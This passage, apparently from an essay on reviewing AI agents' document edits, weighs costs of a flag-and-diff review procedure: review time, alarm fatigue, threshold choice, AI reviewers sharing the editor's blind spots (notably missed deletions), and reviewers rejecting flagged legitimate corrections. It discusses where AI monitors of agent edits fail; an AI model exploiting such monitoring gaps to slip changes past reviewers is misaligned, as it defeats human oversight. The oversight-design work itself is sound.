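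The same planted changes can test the software. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI program that looks for mistakes in scientific papers this way. The program found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and 55.9% of those in ordinary text. To measure precision, people checked 316 of its flags on unaltered papers and confirmed 83.2% of them.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious drawback is the time the review takes. At 37 seconds each, the pace of the students who gave reasons for their decisions, the 27 flagged edits would take about 17 minutes. Spending five seconds on each of the other 173 would add about 14 minutes. A faster review is likely to catch fewer meaning changes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up a limited number of figures to check a financial draft. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three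 and all of them with nine, though this isn't direct evidence about people. For an email, restricting the agent and glancing at the diff may be enough.

Alarm fatigue is harder to answer. In the example, 19 of the 27 flags are false, and reviewers may learn to dismiss them all. A higher threshold would reduce the false flags, but the best setting seems to depend on the person. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct spelling in short texts with a simulated checker. On easy texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with a more sensitive setting, while the weaker ones did better with a less sensitive one. The pattern did not hold on difficult texts. Participants were no more likely than chance to prefer the setting that suited them. A team should therefore choose its threshold by testing reviewers with planted changes instead of asking which setting they like.

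A review tool can also miss the same problems as the editor, especially if the same model does both jobs. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, so combining different models helps. But the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to behave. Three AI reviewers each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human reviewers' 1,912 concerns, and together only 6.9%. Many of those concerns were about whether a rule was needed, which is harder to judge than whether an edit removed the word "may". Still, the result is a strong argument against replacing a human reviewer with several AI reviewers.

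The procedure partly addresses this problem because its rules and word diff don't depend on a model's judgement, and because the tool has access to the base version, which Litvak's systems did not have. People may also catch some of what the model misses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

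Finally, the tool will flag legitimate corrections. If an agent editing a report on a six-week trial changes "the drug reduced relapse" to "the drug may have reduced relapse", it has changed the meaning and improved the report. The flag is correct, but the reviewer may take it as a reason to reject the edit. Evidence from Wikipedia suggests this risk is real. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) compared edits that scored just below and just above the threshold at which software marks an edit as possibly damaging. The two groups should be almost equally good, yet moderators reversed under 6% of the unflagged edits and about 17% of the flagged ones.

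More neutral wording might help, such as "This edit makes the claim less certain" instead of "possibly damaging", which already judges the edit. A team can test its wording by planting a few justified corrections among the other changes and counting how many of those corrections reviewers reject.
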